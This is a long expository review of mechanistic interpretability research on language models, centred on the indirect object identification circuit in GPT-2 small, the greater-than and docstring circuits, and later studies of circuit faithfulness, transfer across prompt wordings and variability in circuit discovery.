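Language models usually have to calculate within a longer question or a program. Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026), in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, gave three Llama-3 models the same calculations as bare arithmetic, word problems and Python code. The format strongly affected accuracy. The smallest model got 21% of multiplications right as bare arithmetic, 48% as word problems and 73% as code.

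Even so, many of the same late-layer neurons were important in all three formats. Naganna and colleagues took calculations that a model got right in one format and wrong in another, and copied the shared neurons' activations from the successful run into the failed one. For Llama-3-8B, they report that copying from code or word problems into bare sums corrected over 97% of failures in addition and subtraction and 80–85% in multiplication. Copying the same number of random neurons corrected almost none.

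They conclude that the formats share one circuit, which sometimes ends up in the wrong state, but the experiment supports a narrower claim. In Llama-3-8B, a simple classifier can read the answer from the internal state by layer 19, and the copied neurons start at layer 16. Copying them may therefore transfer an answer the model has already computed. If so, the shared neurons help output the answer in every format, but the earlier steps that find the numbers and choose the operation could still differ. The neurons' roles also vary somewhat between formats. On average, only 31% of the shared neurons fitted exactly the same set of rules in all three, although most of the sets overlapped.

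### Longer numbers and written working

Nearly all of these experiments use numbers that fit in one token, a limit that is even lower for GPT-J (361) and Pythia-6.9B (557) than for the Llama models. Real text contains prices, populations and decimals that take several tokens. Prompts with single-token answers don't test whether a model can work out a carry before it writes the digits that produce it. For example, a model that writes the answer to 499,600 + 500 = 500,100 three digits at a time has to work out that the last three digits will carry in order to begin correctly with "500".

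Other models split numbers differently. Gemma-2-9B gives every digit its own token, and Kantamneni and Tegmark point out that it must therefore use additional steps to combine them. Nikankin and colleagues say that studying a model with single-digit tokens might lead to different conclusions.

The experiments also require the model to answer immediately, while a model that reasons in writing can split a calculation into steps. Claude 3.5 Haiku said it had carried the 1, but that was not how it had produced 95 in one step. If a model writes down each column's result before giving the total, however, it can use those results as input. The circuits for one-step sums might still handle each column, but they would not describe the whole calculation.

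## Why are language models studied with templates such as indirect object identification?

An arithmetic problem has one right answer, but most unfinished sentences have several reasonable continuations. Researchers therefore trace how a model handles language by writing templates in which one continuation is right and a specific alternative is wrong. The best-known such task is indirect object identification (IOI), in which the model must name the person who receives something.

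Before Wang and colleagues published their circuit for indirect object identification (IOI) in 2022, most work either explained simple behaviours in small models or described larger models in general terms. To their knowledge, theirs was the largest attempt yet to trace a natural behaviour from input to output in a language model. They chose IOI because it involves real grammar and follows a simple rule, which is to output whichever of the two names isn't the subject of the last clause.

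### The prompts

All 15 templates name two people, repeat one name and end with "to". In 13 of them, one person gives the other an object. In the other two, the people argue and one says something to the other.

Each template comes in two name orders. In the ABBA order the recipient comes first, as in "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The BABA order swaps the first two names, and the answer is still "Mary". If every prompt used ABBA, a model could score perfectly by always repeating the first name.

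Every name, place and object is a single token, so all sentences from one template with the same name order have the same length, and each position has the same grammatical role.

The reference prompts for mean ablation contain three unrelated names, as in "When Anna and Paul went to the store, Tom gave a drink to". Wang and colleagues also used them for path patching, a technique they introduced. Path patching changes a head's output only along chosen routes, such as the direct route to the logits, while ordinary patching changes it for every later component that uses it. Path patching also holds the other heads at their original outputs. This separates heads that affect the prediction directly from heads that work through others. Wang and colleagues started at the logits, found the heads that directly affect them, then the heads that affect those heads, and so on back towards the input.

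### One sentence through the circuit

The 26 heads fall into seven classes. Here is what each does in "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to":

| Class | Heads | Role |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Duplicate token | 3 | At the second "John", attend to the first "John" |
| Previous token | 2 | At "went", record that the word before was "John" |
| Induction | 4 | At the second "John", use that record to attend to "went", which is another way to detect the repetition |
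| S-inhibition (S for subject) | 4 | At the final "to", attend to the second "John" and steer the name movers away from "John" |
| Name mover | 3 | At the final "to", attend to "Mary" and raise its logit |
| Negative name mover | 2 | At the final "to", lower the logit of the name they attend to |
| Backup name mover | 8 | Take over the copying if researchers ablate the name movers |

The S-inhibition heads pass on two signals, the name "John" and the position of its first occurrence. To separate the two, Wang and colleagues patched in these heads' outputs from altered sentences. In the BABA version, "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", "John" is still the repeated name but first appears where "Mary" was. When the heads' outputs from this sentence are patched into the original, the name movers avoid "Mary" and copy "John". Across the dataset, reversing the position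 signal in this way changed the average logit difference from 3.55 to −0.99. Reversing only the name signal lowered it to 1.77, so position matters more. When Mueller and colleagues later searched for the best match between signals and whole heads, three of the four heads matched the position signal and one matched the name signal.

The name movers give "Mary" an average attention weight of 0.59. To check that these heads copy names in general, Wang and colleagues calculated what each head would output if it attended only to a given name. That name was among the five highest-scoring tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

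Surprisingly, ablating all three name movers reduced the logit difference by only 5%, because backup heads took over. Wang and colleagues suggest that GPT-2 learned to compensate because of dropout, which randomly disables parts of the network during training. Only four of the eight backup heads normally behave much like name movers, and the researchers chose the eight using a somewhat arbitrary cut-off.

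### The circuit's scores

The 87% faithfulness score doesn't show whether the circuit includes everything the model uses. If a model has two separate ways to get the answer, a circuit that contains only one of them can be perfectly faithful. Wang and colleagues therefore added a completeness test. Removing any set of the circuit's heads from the circuit should leave the same logit difference as removing them from the full model.

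There are 2²⁶ ≈ 67 million such sets of heads, too many to test them all. Random sets and whole classes of heads gave only small gaps, but a search for sets with large gaps found one of 3.09, which is 87% of the model's original logit difference. The sets it found mixed heads from several classes, and Wang and colleagues couldn't say what the circuit was missing.

They also tested whether the circuit was minimal, meaning that every head in it has an effect. For each head, they looked for a set of other heads whose removal would reveal its effect. Every head passed, but the effects ranged from about 1% of the original logit difference for some backup heads to over 35% for one duplicate token head.

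Faithfulness alone is weak evidence. For example, a simpler 13-head circuit that leaves out the backup and negative name movers has a logit difference within 0.1 of the full model's, while the 26-head circuit is off by 0.46. The larger circuit did better on the completeness test with random sets, but the gaps found by targeted search were similarly large in both.

The circuit also doesn't fully account for the computation, because Wang and colleagues left every MLP running. Removing any one MLP layer except the first did little harm. Removing every MLP layer after the first changed the logit difference to −1.1, so the wrong name had the higher logit.

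Finally, they used the circuit to predict a failure. If the model finds the answer by detecting which name occurs twice, repeating the other name should cause errors. They inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" before the part about giving. GPT-2 small then rated the wrong name as more likely 23.4% of the time, up from 0.7%. When the extra sentence was about John instead, the error rate was 0.4%, so extra text alone didn't cause the errors. They acknowledge that someone could have found these examples without the circuit. They also don't fully understand them, because the S-inhibition heads now attend to the second "Mary" as well, a pattern that doesn't occur with the original or reference prompts.

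### What the design gains and loses

An average over many sentences is only meaningful if each position has the same role in all of them. In the example's template, the tenth token is always the repeated name. If some names took three tokens, the tenth would sometimes be "store" or "to" instead, and the average would mix tokens with different roles. The names are therefore limited to one token each, so the circuit doesn't describe how the model handles names that take several tokens.

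Averaging an ablated head's output within a template removes "Mary" and "John", but it can keep the information that a name belongs at a certain position. The circuit's 26 heads therefore don't have to compute that information.

Contrasting two similar prompts has a similar effect. Suppose that some head detects that a person's name should come next and raises the logits of both names by 3. With made-up numbers:

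| | "Mary" | "John" | "the" | Logit difference | Most likely word |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full model | 16 | 12 | 14 | 4 | "Mary" |
| Head removed | 13 | 9 | 14 | 4 | "the" |

Removing this head changes the model's answer but not the logit difference. Patching from the sentence about Anna, Paul and Tom would not reveal the head either, because a name should also come next in that sentence, so the head's output would barely change.

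The same applies to everything else the two prompts share. The model has to recognise that the text is English, that "Mary" and "John" are people, and that a new clause has begun. Real text constantly requires this kind of processing, but comparing the two prompts hides it. Researchers leave it out on purpose, since a circuit that included everything GPT-2 does with a sentence would be too large to study. The resulting circuit describes how GPT-2 small chooses between two names when it is already likely to write a name.

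Wang and colleagues could easily score 100,000 prompts because each answer was one token, but comparing two names leaves out every other word the model might write.

Researchers who know the rule in advance know what to look for. If the model has to notice a repetition, for example, some head must connect the second "John" to the first. But behaviours with such neat rules may be unusually easy to explain. More than one rule can also fit the prompts. "Output the name that occurs once" and "output the name that isn't the subject of the last clause" give the same answer on every template. Their results differ only when "Mary" also occurs twice, because the first rule then gives no answer and the second still gives "Mary". GPT-2 small does much worse on these prompts but still prefers "Mary" about 77% of the time, so it doesn't seem to rely on counting names alone.

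### Years and docstrings

Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023), in *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?*, applied the same approach to numbers. A typical prompt is "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", which should continue with a number above 32. They filled the template with 120 nouns for things that have a duration. They left out years such as 1700 because GPT-2's tokenizer normally encodes each as a single token, so ordinary text would never give the model "17" and "00" as consecutive tokens.

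"How Does GPT-2 Compute Greater-Than?" uses prompts with many right answers, so it scores the model by adding the probabilities of all end years after the start year and subtracting those of the other years. GPT-2 small scored 81.7%. The reference prompts change the start year to one ending in "01", which makes almost any end year valid. The noun, the century and the need for a number stay the same, so comparing the two sets of prompts doesn't show how the model handles them.

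In this circuit, a few attention heads bring the "32" to the end of the sentence. The last four MLP layers do most of the remaining computation, and three of them directly make later years more likely. When Hanna and colleagues ran the rest of the model on the "01" prompts, the circuit kept 89.5% of the original score. When they instead ran the circuit on the "01" prompts and the rest of the model on the original prompts, the score fell to −36.6%. The greater-than circuit complements the IOI circuit, which covers only attention heads, because it explains some of what MLPs do.

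*A circuit for Python docstrings in a 4-layer attention-only transformer* started from natural text. The researchers searched a dataset of code for places where a four-layer model did much better than a three-layer one. They found that the larger model could fill in docstrings, the descriptions that programmers write inside functions. If a function takes the arguments "load", "size", "files" and "last", and the docstring has already described the first two, the next argument it describes should be "files". They then generated similar prompts with random words as argument names, and the four-layer model got about 75% right.

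Several rules would give the right answer here. The model could find the last argument described and copy the one that followed it in the definition, or it could count lines and copy the third argument. The researchers think it does both to some degree. To isolate the first method, they added extra arguments to the definition so that counting lines would give the wrong answer. Accuracy fell to 56%, and the circuit they found recovered at most half of the model's performance. The change made the question clearer but the prompts less like real code. They didn't study how the model determines that an argument name should come next.

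In the function definition, one head in this circuit attends to the last few tokens, and in the docstring it acts as an induction head. A test that used only one of these parts of the prompt would have missed the other behavior.

### From case study to benchmark

Once researchers had an accepted explanation of IOI, they could use it to test new methods. Mueller and colleagues included IOI in their MIB benchmark because many people had already studied it. They generated 40,000 prompts and kept a private test set with new names and objects to check that circuits don't depend on particular words. They also fixed the reference prompt for each input, because changing it changes the task. For example, if the reference replaces one name with a random name, the circuit has to prefer the right name to a random one, which isn't the same as producing the right name.

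Several methods do almost perfectly on IOI in GPT-2 small. On a measure of how far circuits of various sizes depart from the full model, where 0 is best, random circuits score 0.75 and the best method, exact patching of every connection, scores 0.02. Mueller and colleagues also built a model with a known IOI circuit, so they could check whether each method ranked the real connections above the others. On this test, where 1 is best, exact patching scored 0.28, random rankings 0.44 and the best method 0.81. Exact patching may have scored low partly because it is slow, so they ran it on fewer examples. Even so, reproducing the model's behaviour on IOI prompts is not enough to show that a method has found the right connections.

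In 2026, researchers still use Wang and colleagues' circuit as a reference. *IBCircuit* (2026) tests a new circuit-finding method partly by whether it can reproduce known circuits, including this one. But the original circuit failed its hardest completeness test, so a method that found the missing parts could look worse than one that repeated the omission. The search in *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* avoids this problem because it keeps the whole published circuit and looks for heads to add. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) uses the circuit because others had already assigned the heads their roles. The paper's main experiments use much larger models and components that its authors chose, so IOI provides a test in which they couldn't pick convenient components.

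The greater-than task has a similar use. Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* trained a replacement for GPT-2 small's MLPs, similar to the one Lindsey and colleagues built for Claude 3.5 Haiku. It found features that respond to larger numbers in dates, prices and percentages. But one of the most influential features favoured 62 as an end year even when the start year was 90, unlike the neurons Hanna and colleagues described. Goodfire selected its features with a single prompt about a war that began in 1711 and measured each feature in isolation, so the disagreement could come from the method.

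IOI is also a poor test for AI agents that do interpretability research because it is so well known. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) includes an answer in which GPT-5 describes the IOI circuit and cites published work for the head numbers. An agent could therefore give a good answer from memory without being able to analyse an unfamiliar model.

Researchers also use the prompts to compare models. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (2026) fills 12 templates from lists of 149 names, 16 places and 16 objects, and looks for the smallest set of heads that is sufficient for the task by its own measure. GPT-2 small needs three heads, but five copies that other researchers trained with different random seeds need only two. This measure differs from Wang and colleagues' criteria, so the result doesn't reduce their circuit to three heads. *Transformers converge to invariant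 algorithmic cores* (2026) runs IOI on six models, including Llama-3.1 and Gemma-2. In five of them, bringing performance close to chance required removing a small part of the internal state at both the repeated name and the end of the prompt. In GPT-2 small, removing it at the repeated name was enough, so GPT-2 small may not be typical, although it is the most-studied model.

Adhikari (2026), in *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers*, trained small models only on a symbolic version of IOI, and one layer with two heads was enough for perfect accuracy. The task itself therefore requires far fewer than the 26 heads in GPT-2 small's circuit, but GPT-2 small had to learn it along with everything else in its training text.

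### How often does GPT-2 small get the answer right?

The answer depends heavily on the prompts and the scoring:

| Prompts | What counts as right | GPT-2 small |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wang and colleagues | The right name scores above the other name | 99.3% |
| Mueller and colleagues | The model writes the right name | 92% |
| Moghadasi and Ghaderi | The first word the model writes is the right name | 79.7% |

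Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026) report the last figure in *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations*, where they tested 300 prompts with four sentence forms and eight objects. They describe it as consistent with Wang and colleagues' results, but their test is stricter, since a model that continues with "the" fails it and can still pass the comparison of two names. The stricter kind of score can even make a stronger model look worse. Llama-3.1 8B scores only 69% on Mueller and colleagues' prompts, perhaps because it more often continues with something other than a name.

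Most of the failures in Moghadasi and Ghaderi's test came from one object, "the keys", for which GPT-2 small failed on 42 of 45 prompts. With the other seven objects it failed on 19 of 255, an accuracy of 92.5%, which is close to the MIB figure. When Moghadasi and Ghaderi generated new prompts with other random seeds, the failure rate for "the keys" was always at least 75%. The model may fail on these prompts because "the keys to" often continues as "the keys to the house", and the test would count "the" as a failure.

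They also looked for an internal cause. The feature that differed most between failures and successes was labeled "cryptographic keys", which suggested that the model was confusing two meanings of the word. But with that feature removed, the model got two of the 45 prompts right instead of three. With different random seeds, other features usually ranked first. The choice of object was not supposed to matter, but one word changed the model's accuracy by more than 80 percentage points, and the cause is still unknown.

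## Does a circuit found on one wording hold on another?

Wang and colleagues used 15 similar templates to find their 26-head circuit for identifying indirect objects in GPT-2 small, but the model can also complete many sentences that fit none of these templates. If the circuit describes how the model identifies a recipient in general, it should also account for the model's behavior when the wording changes. Researchers have tested this on the published circuits and, more recently, on circuits they found automatically for many versions of the same task.

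### When both names occur twice

Wang and colleagues' algorithm doesn't produce an answer when both names occur twice, but Wang and colleagues tested only the full model on such prompts. Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, tested the circuit as well. They inserted either one sentence about Mary or two. With two, her name occurs more often than John's, but "Mary" is still the right answer in both cases.

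| Prompts | Logit difference, full model | Logit difference, circuit | Circuit ÷ model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 3.484 | 3.119 | 0.895 |
| "Mary" occurs twice | 2.118 | 2.722 | 1.285 |
| "Mary" occurs three times | 1.227 | 3.174 | 2.586 |

As in Wang and colleagues' test, the model does worse but still prefers "Mary". Its logit difference of 2.118 means that "Mary" gets about 89% of the two names' combined probability. The circuit does much better than the model, although it should have failed.

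The circuit gets the right answer because the ablation removes the information that "Mary" is also repeated, which would otherwise interfere. In the published circuit, the only route into the heads that detect repetition starts at the second "John". To test the circuit, Nainani and colleagues had to ablate every other route, including those from the repeated "Mary". The remaining heads could detect only that "John" occurred twice, so they always steered the model away from "John". One of the S-inhibition heads gives "John" more than twice as much attention as "Mary" in the circuit, but divides its attention about equally between the two names in the full model.

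Nainani and colleagues then reconnected the repeated "Mary" to the same heads. They added 10 connections to the original 110 for the prompts with two Marys, and 20 for those with three. The extended circuits had faithfulness scores of 0.77 and 0.78 and contained the same 26 heads as the original. Some of this overlap was guaranteed, because the search began with the old circuit and added to it. But Nainani and colleagues also measured the effect of every head in the model on the new prompts, and the same name movers and S-inhibition heads had the largest effects.

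So the heads transfer to the new prompts, but the simple algorithm doesn't. If the model detects both repetitions, something else must determine which name it suppresses. A head that attends mainly to the first name may be partly responsible, since the model does better when the right answer is the first name in the sentence. Nainani and colleagues left the details to future work.

### Bad cases among the original sentences

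A circuit can also fail on the kind of sentence used to find it. In *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024) looked for the inputs on which the published circuits for indirect objects, greater-than and docstrings perform worst. For each task, they took 1,000 prompts to complete and 1,000 others to supply the replacement outputs, and ran all one million pairs.

They scored each run by its KL divergence, which compares the probabilities that the circuit and the full model give to every word in the vocabulary and is 0 if they match. If the full model were certain of one word, a divergence of 5.15 would mean that the circuit gave that word a probability of about 0.6%.

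| Circuit | Mean divergence | 99th percentile | Worst case |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Indirect object | 5.15 | 9.25 | 14.64 |
| Docstring | 3.91 | 8.03 | 12.07 |
| Greater-than | 2.09 | 4.23 | 5.31 |

Many of the worst indirect-object prompts were about giving a kiss or a necklace. uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso suspect that parts of the model outside the circuit become active when the object is romantic. Their dataset contained only eight objects, so other objects may also cause problems.

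In seven of the ten worst cases for docstrings, the replacement outputs came from the same function, which had an argument called "file". The circuit tended to predict "file" even though the prompt it was completing didn't contain that word.

The greater-than circuit held up better. Its worst cases combined a late start year, such as one ending in 94, with replacements from a year ending in 01. Even in the ten worst cases, the circuit's most likely answer matched the model's.

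This is a harsher test than the circuits' discoverers used. The replacement outputs could come from a sentence with a different object and place, and the score counts every word in the vocabulary, while the indirect-object circuit is meant to explain only the choice between two names. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (Geng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) later found that the docstring circuit gave the same answer as the model only 34% of the time, but the indirect-object circuit did so 99% of the time. Much of the indirect-object circuit's divergence from the model may therefore concern words other than the answer.

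### 136 pairs of variants

Rai and colleagues made a much broader comparison, using 32 variants of four tasks on three models: GPT-2 small, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. They paired variants that differ in one respect, such as the order of the names, the number of items or the kind of label.

For each variant, they found a circuit with EAP-IG, a method that uses gradients to estimate how much each connection matters. They kept the top 5% of connections and tested the circuit on new prompts. To see whether the circuit for variant A transfers to variant B, they calculated

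shortfall = faithfulness of B's own circuit on B − faithfulness of A's circuit on B

and counted a failure if the shortfall was larger than the random variation between samples of test prompts. That variation was typically about 6 percentage points.

| Task | Transfers both ways | One way only | Neither way |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Indirect object | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Entity binding | 28 | 70 | 3 |
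| Addition | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Sequence completion | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| All | 43 | 86 | 7 |

In entity binding, the model reads a list such as "The key is in box A, the cup is in box B" and has to name the contents of one box. In sequence completion, it continues a repeating list of names.

The totals mostly reflect entity binding, which accounts for 101 of the 136 pairs. Of the other 35 pairs, 15 transferred both ways, 16 transferred one way and 4 did not transfer in either direction. Whether a circuit transfers also depends on the task. Every sequence-completion pair transferred both ways in all three models, but only 3 of the 21 indirect-object pairs did.

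The failures vary widely in size. No addition circuit fell short by more than about 3 points, so the two one-way results for addition have little practical importance. In Qwen, the circuit for questions about the first of eight boxes scored only 0.27 on questions about the last box, while the circuit for last-box questions scored 0.93 on them.

In the other direction, the circuit for the last box scored 1.22 on questions about the first box, while the first box's own circuit scored 0.80. This counts as a successful transfer because the test rejects only scores that are too low. Nainani and colleagues' score of 2.586, which was an artefact of ablation, would also have passed. The figure of 43 two-way transfers may therefore be too high.

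The best evidence that two wordings use different mechanisms is that neither wording's circuit works on the other. When transfer fails in only one direction, one mechanism may include the other. Of the seven pairs that failed both ways, three replace ordinary names with labels such as "Person X" and "Person Y", and this change caused failures in all three models. In GPT-2 small, the circuit for names scored 0.56 on labels, compared with 0.83 for the labels' own circuit. The circuit for labels scored 0.60 on names, compared with 0.73 for the names' own circuit.

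### One circuit for two unrelated tasks

A circuit might score well on many wordings because the model handles them all in the same way, or because the circuit contains several mechanisms. To see whether faithfulness can tell these apart, Rai and colleagues searched for a single circuit on a dataset that was half addition and half entity binding. These are the results for Llama:

| Circuit found on | Faithfulness on addition | Faithfulness on entity binding |
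| --- | --- | --- |
| Addition only | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Entity binding only | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Half of each | 0.92 | 0.70 |

With the same number of connections, the mixed circuit did at least as well on each task as the circuit made for that task. Of its connections, 28% were in both single-task circuits, 15% only in the addition circuit, 55% only in the entity-binding circuit and 2% in neither.

The two tasks don't need equal shares of the mixture. When indirect-object prompts made up 30% of a mixture with sequence completion, the circuit found in GPT-2 small reached 88% of the faithfulness of a circuit found on indirect-object prompts alone.

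Mixing tasks doesn't always produce a circuit that is faithful on both. With EAP, a cruder method related to EAP-IG, the circuit for addition and entity binding scored 0.71 on addition but only 0.08 on entity binding. Still, one successful case is enough to show that high faithfulness on a varied dataset doesn't establish that the model uses a single mechanism.

The circuits' size probably makes it easier for them to mix mechanisms. Llama has roughly a million connections in this kind of graph, so a 5% circuit contains about 50,000. A circuit that large could easily contain two mechanisms, and nobody could check by eye whether it does.

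### The same head with different inputs

Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, trace a separate circuit for each prompt. They start with the components that directly affect the answer. For each attention head, they look for a small set of signals whose removal would stop the head from attending where it does. A signal is the part of an earlier component's output that lies along one direction to which the head responds. They then find the heads that sent those signals and repeat the search for those heads, working back through the model.

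They did this for indirect-object prompts with 15 wordings and both name orders, then grouped the circuits by similarity. In GPT-2 small, the circuits formed two clusters, one for each name order, and the rest of the wording made no clear difference. In Pythia-160M, a model of about the same size, the circuits formed more clusters, which matched differences in wording.

The two GPT-2 clusters share many signals, but one name mover receives very different input in each. In "Then, Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to", four earlier heads mark "Kelly" as the second item in a pair, and the name mover attends to the name with that mark. This can't work when the right name comes first, so the name mover then relies on vaguer signals about parallel or repeated structure.

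A language model wrote these descriptions after reading text that strongly activates each signal. For 63% of the GPT-2 signals, the description fitted strongly activating text better than random text. Franco and colleagues consider the descriptions suggestive.

The difference between name orders doesn't depend on the descriptions, however. Rai and colleagues found it in GPT-2 small with two other methods:

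| Method | First-name circuit on second-name prompts | Those prompts' own circuit | Second-name circuit on first-name prompts | Those prompts' own circuit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EAP-IG | 0.52 | 0.85 | 0.55 | 0.59 |
| Ablating connections one at a time | 0.54 | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.87 |

Here "first-name" means the right answer is the first name in the sentence. With both methods, the first-name circuit transfers poorly to the other order, while the second-name circuit transfers fairly well. Wang and colleagues searched for one circuit using both orders together, so the 26 heads they found may combine two partly overlapping mechanisms.

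Franco and colleagues also translated the prompts into Spanish, French and Portuguese and ran them on a multilingual model, mGPT. The circuits grouped first by name order and then by language. The model used many of the same heads in every language, but some signals were specific to one language. More closely related languages had more similar circuits, although four languages give only six pairs to compare.

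### Agreement between subject and verb

Overlap between wordings is lowest on a task where the model has to choose a singular or plural verb, as after "The book on the table" or "The books on the table". Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, found a separate circuit for each of 1,000 such prompts in GPT-2 small. The prompts came from several templates, which fell into two groups. Circuits shared many connections within a group but almost none between groups.

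Wu and colleagues found that circuits for the indirect-object and greater-than tasks also varied with the template, in both GPT-2 small and Pythia-160M. People who try to control a model by changing its circuits may therefore find that a change that works on one wording doesn't work on another. Wu and colleagues describe a case in which patching in a circuit meant to encourage plural verbs made the model favour singular ones, because the circuit came from a different prompt.

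OpenAI's weight-sparse Python models had different circuits for different templates on two tasks: closing a string with the right quotation mark, and choosing between "else" and "elif". The models were tested on the expectation that training a model with few nonzero weights might force it to use one circuit for all templates.

Circuits for different templates overlapped more as the models became sparser. But the overlap between circuits for different tasks increased about as much as the overlap between circuits for different quotation-mark templates. A sparse model may have to reuse its few connections for everything, so the higher overlap isn't good evidence that it has learned one general method.

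### Noise from the search

Circuits differ somewhat even when the wording stays the same. Rai and colleagues divided the prompts for one variant into two halves and found a circuit on each. They measured overlap as the number of shared connections divided by the number that appear in either circuit:

| Circuits compared | Overlap |
| --- | --- |
| Two halves of the same variant | 0.58 |
| Variants that transfer both ways (median) | 0.54 |
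| Variants that transfer one way (median) | 0.55 |
| Variants that transfer neither way (median) | 0.45 |
| Two random sets of connections | 0.03 |

Disagreement between variants is therefore mostly no greater than disagreement between two samples of the same variant. It is slightly greater only for the pairs that fail in both directions.

Some transfer failures probably also come from poor circuits. The circuit that Rai and colleagues found for Qwen with three boxes scored 0.41 on its own prompts, while the four-box circuit scored 0.90 on the same prompts. The three-box circuit failed on all six of the other box counts, but the circuits for those counts all transferred to three boxes. These six pairs are among the 70 one-way results in entity binding, and the simplest explanation for them is that the search found a poor circuit for three boxes. The allowance for random variation covers only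 the choice of test prompts, so it doesn't correct for a poor circuit.

Wu and colleagues traced part of the noise to the way EAP-IG scores connections. The method changes the input gradually from one prompt to another and records, at each step, the gradient, which is how strongly the answer responds to a small change in the connection's signal. It then multiplies the average gradient by the total change in the signal. Here is an example with made-up numbers:

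| Step | Change in signal | Gradient | Actual effect |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 4 | 4 |

The total effect is 4. EAP-IG multiplies the average gradient, 2, by the total change, 10, and gets 20. Wu and colleagues' own method multiplies each step's gradient by the change in that step, which gives 4. Its circuits were at least as consistent between samples as EAP-IG's, and often more consistent. Wu and colleagues used their own method to compare agreement templates, so EAP-IG's scoring error can't explain the near-zero overlap there.

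Faithfulness scores for single prompts are noisy too. The circuit for one agreement prompt was 0.27 away from a perfect score with 31 connections and about 80 away with more connections. The score is calculated by dividing by the change in the full model's output between the two prompts of a pair, so when that change is close to zero, a small error can shift the score enormously. A very poor score on one prompt is therefore weak evidence that the model uses a different mechanism there.

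### Can faithfulness pick the better circuit?

Comparing wordings requires a score that ranks circuits correctly. Geng and colleagues tested this with pairs of circuits of equal size. They counted a mistake when the circuit whose probabilities were closer to the model's on one set of prompts matched the model's answers less often on another set. These are the results for circuits from four automatic methods, on four tasks in pretrained language models:

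| Search method | Mistakes, replacing outputs from other prompts | Average cost | Mistakes, replacing with zeros | Average cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EAP | 15.9% | 1.8 points | 44.1% | 4.1 points |
| EAP-IG | 24.4% | 1.1 points | 37.6% | 1.4 points |
| ACDC | 20.6% | 0.9 points | 39.9% | 1.4 points |
| Edge-SP | 13.2% | 2.0 points | 42.9% | 11.8 points |

When the replacement outputs come from other prompts, most mistakes are between circuits that match the model's answers about equally often, so they wouldn't explain a shortfall like the one between the first and last box. Using zeros as the replacement is much riskier. In a separate experiment with edited versions of the greater-than circuit, it led to the wrong choice in 53% of pairs, and in those pairs the chosen circuit matched the model's answers an average of 26 points less often than the other circuit.

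Geng and colleagues attribute the mistakes to the altered inputs that a circuit receives when everything around it is ablated. They took 100 cases in which the score had led to the wrong choice on both sets of prompts, and restored some of the original signals outside the circuits. This reversed 96 of the choices. They tried up to 50 combinations of signals per case, so some reversals could be luck, but to count, a combination also had to work on prompts not used in the search. The inflated score that Nainani and colleagues found has the same kind of cause.

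Their standard for the better circuit has limits of its own. It still involves ablation, and it checks only whether the answers match.

### Several circuits for one task

There may be no single right circuit, even for one wording. In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) searched GPT-2 small for circuits that could do a task with every other connection set to zero. After finding one, they searched again with a penalty for reusing its connections.

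On the indirect-object task, they found two circuits, with 1,158 and 1,289 connections, that both ranked the right name above the wrong one every time. The circuits shared 96 connections, or 4.1% of all the connections in either one. Random sets of the same sizes would share about 46. When they ran the search 20 times, the circuits averaged 99.6% accuracy, but only 11 connections appeared in all 20. They also found pairs of accurate circuits with little overlap for every other task they tried, including docstrings.

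Chen and colleagues also give a theoretical reason to expect this. If a model's answer depends roughly on a sum of many small contributions, many subsets of them can add up to nearly the same total. Suppose that 20 connections each contribute 1 and the right answer requires a total of 10. There are 184,756 ways to choose 10 connections, and many pairs of these choices have no connection in common.

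They conclude that circuits are still meaningful, but that each is only one of many ways the model can do the task. They also argue that the alternatives are active during normal operation, unlike the backup heads that Wang and colleagues found, which take over after ablation.

Their experiments don't clearly establish this last point, because a circuit that works with everything else set to zero is sufficient for the task, but the full model might not rely on it. For example, the smallest circuit they found chooses the right name 86.7% of the time with just three connections, which run from the input to the first MLP layer, from there to one attention head, and from that head to the output.

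That head is one of the two negative name movers in Wang and colleagues' circuit. These heads normally lower the right answer's score. In the three-connection circuit, the head gets no information about where to attend, so it should attend to every word equally. It would then lower the score of "John" twice and of "Mary" once, leaving "Mary" with the higher score. If so, the circuit gets the right answer by a method quite unlike the one researchers have traced in the full model.

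Chen and colleagues also searched for circuits that avoid these three connections. They found circuits that worked well for each name order separately, but none that worked well for both. When the name order is fixed, a circuit can succeed by always giving the first name or always giving the second, so the circuits they found may not be identifying the recipient.

The circuit found also depends on choices made in the search. Chen and colleagues got different circuits from EAP by changing only the names in the prompts, and from ACDC by changing the order in which it checks the heads within a layer. With a third method, the lowest overlap between two runs was 0.34 when the circuit had to match all of the model's probabilities and 0.06 when it only had to get the answer right. Fewer circuits can meet the stricter target, so some of the variation comes from using a loose one.

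### Different connections, same method?

Two circuits can contain different connections and still do the same thing. In Llama, the circuits for adding two numbers and three numbers have an overlap of 0.36, compared with 0.58 for circuits found on two halves of one variant's prompts. But each circuit is as faithful on the other's prompts as the circuit found on those prompts. Researchers who measured only overlap might have concluded that the model adds two numbers and three numbers in different ways.

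Conversely, GPT-2 small uses the same name mover for both name orders but with different signals, so a list of heads would not show the difference. This makes the near-zero overlap between agreement templates hard to interpret. Overlap that low is unlikely to be noise, but Wu and colleagues provide little evidence about what the two groups of circuits compute. The model could be using two methods for agreement, or carrying out one method in two places.

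### Families of prompts, single prompts, or neither

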